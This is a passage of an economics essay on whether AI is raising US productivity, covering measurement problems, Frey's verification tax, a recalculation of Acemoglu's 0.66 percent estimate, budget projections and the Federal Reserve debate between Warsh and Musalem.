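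Share prices offer a quicker but less reliable test of hidden capital. If investors valued heavy AI users no more highly than other firms with the same recorded assets, there would be little sign of hidden capital. However, the Bloomberg index of AI companies fell by as much as 10 percent in October 2026, as Levin (2026) notes in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*. By this test, these companies would have lost much of their hidden capital within a month, even though their employees knew as much as before.

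### Subscriptions, prices and data centers

How firms pay for AI affects measured output even when the technology is the same. If an insurer's own engineers spend $1 million building an AI system, statisticians count it as investment, and GDP rises by $1 million. If the insurer pays $1 million for subscriptions instead, the supplier's value added rises and the insurer's falls by the same amount, unless the insurer sells more or saves on something else. Most firms in the CFO Survey rent AI, so much of their spending on it doesn't count as investment.

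Falling prices for AI are also hard to record. Suppose the insurer pays $1 million for AI in each of two years, and the model handles twice as many claims in the second year. If statisticians record an unchanged price, they miss a doubling of both the supplier's real output and the insurer's inputs. The supplier then looks less productive than it is, and the insurer looks more productive. These errors cancel out in total GDP unless the buyer is a household or a foreign company.

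Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh asked in a speech whether customers will pay more and more for the best models while prices for older ones fall to the cost of running them. The average price per token (the unit of text by which AI companies charge) could then rise even if every model became cheaper.

Better quality in other industries can also go unrecorded. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, described by Imas, AI support cut radiologists' readings of breast scans by 44 percent, and doctors found 29 percent more cancers. If statisticians count a hospital's output in screenings, the saved hours would raise output per hour, but the additional cancers found would not. Counting output can also overstate gains. New book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025, but their average quality fell, so a count of titles would exaggerate the gain to readers.

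These measurement problems are old. Syverson concluded in 2017 that errors in prices and the value of free digital goods were probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. The problems would need to be much worse now than they were then to hide a large gain from AI.

Data-center construction adds to GDP without making AI users more productive, and higher prices can make the investment look larger than it is. If technology companies spend 30 percent more on servers but each server costs 30 percent more, real investment has not grown. The American Action Forum warns that competition for scarce components could turn much of the spending boom into higher prices. There are signs of this in related markets. According to Levin, AI companies' demand for memory chips has helped push up the price of personal computers and accessories by 9.7 percent in a year.

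### Early signs of a boom, or a smaller wave than computers

Brynjolfsson and Imas both think that gains from AI have begun to appear in US productivity data. In the Financial Times in February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote that the government had lowered its estimate of payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs while GDP remained strong. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice the average of the previous decade, and took this as a sign that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. Imas, who had expected the gains to appear soon, wrote in March that the revised figures showed signs of them. Jason Furman also came to share this view.

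The statistics have since become less favorable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now estimates that productivity grew 2.1 percent in 2025, and it has halved its estimate of fourth-quarter output growth. Luck's account of released surplus labor also predicts lower payrolls with steady output, so that pattern cannot show which explanation is right.

Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 percent relative to other workers, after allowing for shocks to their employers. If firms produce as much with fewer beginners, output per hour rises. But another team found that unemployment risk in these occupations began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues date the clear effect to 2024, which is too late to explain the start of the productivity pickup.

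In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) expects less productivity growth from AI than from computers. He argues that computers made it faster to calculate and find information, and that people could mostly trust the results. AI can draft a contract or write code, but its mistakes can look convincing, so an expert has to check the result. Frey calls the time this takes the verification tax, and it has to be subtracted from the time saved on the draft to get the net gain.

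Frey cites a court motion filed by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained citations AI had made up. The opposing lawyers, not the firm, noticed the errors. He also compares two studies. Customer support agents, whose answers are easy to judge, became about 14 percent more productive with AI, while the experienced programmers in METR's first trial became slower. He adds that firms that stop hiring juniors will eventually run out of people able to check AI's work.

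The METR result is now weak support for Frey's argument, since METR's later estimates point to faster work. Programmers can also often check code with automated tests, which take little effort to rerun. The argument is stronger for law, medicine and finance, where a person has to take responsibility for each result.

Frey and Brynjolfsson disagree less about the present than about whether checking AI output will continue to take as much work. Frey thinks AI can deliver broad gains if firms and regulators build audit trails and set standards for review. This is a one-time investment of the kind the J-curve describes. If checking then takes little work, measured productivity should rise as Brynjolfsson expects. But if an expert still has to read every contract in full, the gains will stay small.

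### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise US TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. His method rests on a result known as Hulten's theorem:

**TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks**

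Acemoglu based the first factor on an estimate that AI could do or help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their value. A study of computer vision suggested that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of such tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. He based the second factor on two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, in which the savings averaged 27 percent of labor costs. Labor accounts for a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent. Acemoglu thought even this was too high because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered it to 0.53 percent to allow for harder ones.

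The table repeats his calculation with newer inputs. The second row uses the time savings that US workers reported in mid-2026, and the third is a hypothetical case in which AI reaches twice as many tasks and halves the labor those tasks require.

| | Share of tasks | Saving on labor costs | Labor's share of costs | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 27% | 53% | 0.66% |
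| Workers' reports, mid-2026 | 8.3% | 26% | 53% | 1.1% |
| Wider use and larger savings | 16.6% | 50% | 53% | 4.4% |

The share of tasks is the most clearly outdated input, because workers already use AI for a larger share of their work than Acemoglu expected firms to automate profitably by about 2034. The 23 percent came from systems that a company had to build for one purpose, such as inspecting products, whereas a chatbot subscription covers many tasks at little extra cost. The saving per task that workers report has not risen, although programmers say agents have made them several times faster. If workers turn only a quarter of the time they save into output, the gain in the second row drops to about 0.3 percent.

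Even the third row comes to only about 0.4 points a year over a decade. A much larger effect requires dropping Acemoglu's assumption that AI does little besides make existing tasks cheaper. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes him for leaving out research and argues that productivity growth could double if AI merely let more scientific fields make progress by using more computing power.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of invention, and the distinction explains this disagreement. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were installing it. The electric dynamo led to new products and factory layouts, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The microscope made research more productive and kept adding to growth. Acemoglu's formula treats AI like the light bulb. Baily and colleagues find that generative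 AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but they caution that firms have always taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

### Budgets and interest rates

The Congressional Budget Office already assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*. Fortune (2026) reports that output would be 1 percent higher by 2036 than without AI, partly offsetting slower workforce growth caused by lower immigration. The assumed gain is somewhat higher than Acemoglu's estimate and about equal to the gain executives originally reported to Yotzov and colleagues.

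CSIS warns of a much larger budget risk. Luck estimates that if hiring returns to normal, the government would have to borrow an additional $1.1 trillion over ten years if half of the slowdown in hours reverses, and $2.2 trillion if all of it does. The Budget Office's rule is that 0.1 points of productivity growth are worth about $300 billion, so $2.2 trillion corresponds to a loss of about 0.7 points a year, seven times what the Office attributes to AI. If AI added nothing but the rest of the forecast held, the cost would be closer to $300 billion.

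Before he became Fed chairman, Warsh wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". If AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, the economy can grow faster without raising inflation, and the Fed can lower interest rates. But in a University of Chicago poll of 45 academic economists, which the American Action Forum describes, almost 60 percent expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral interest rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years.

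Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, questions the theory as well as the timing in the argument that AI will allow lower interest rates. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026), he explains that faster productivity growth has two opposite effects on inflation. It lowers companies' costs, but people and companies also borrow and spend more because they expect higher incomes and profits. If the faster growth is temporary, the effect on costs usually dominates and interest rates can fall. If people expect it to last, demand can rise so much that the central bank has to raise rates, so a lasting AI boom would be a poor reason to keep rates low.

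Musalem thinks the timing makes this worse, because companies are already building data centers and rising share prices are encouraging households to spend, while most of the additional supply has yet to arrive. He recommends keeping interest rates high enough to contain inflation now and lowering them if the productivity gains appear. His staff estimated a 25 percent probability that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026.

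Both sides can cite history. In the late 1990s, the Fed under Alan Greenspan recognized that productivity growth had risen and held off raising rates. But Musalem points out that the Fed did not cut rates in response to the productivity growth, and kept its main rate above 5 percent while inflation fell. In the 1970s, Fed officials overestimated productivity growth, set rates too low and let inflation take hold.

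So far, the Fed has not acted on Warsh's argument. It raised its rate by a quarter point in September 2026 and left it at 3.75 to 4 percent in October, higher than when he was nominated. Warsh has said that the findings of the task force he set up on productivity and jobs will not affect current decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the task force's three leaders: a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a Microsoft executive and a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. All three have professional ties to companies with an interest in AI.

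At the task force's conference in November, Warsh said that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, notes that Warsh also spent more time than in earlier speeches on the risks, including a fall in share prices if returns on AI investment disappoint. Musalem said a day later, in *Remarks on the U.S. Economy and Monetary Policy* (2026), that the economy did not yet appear to be in a period of high productivity growth and would probably need several rate increases before the spring of 2027.
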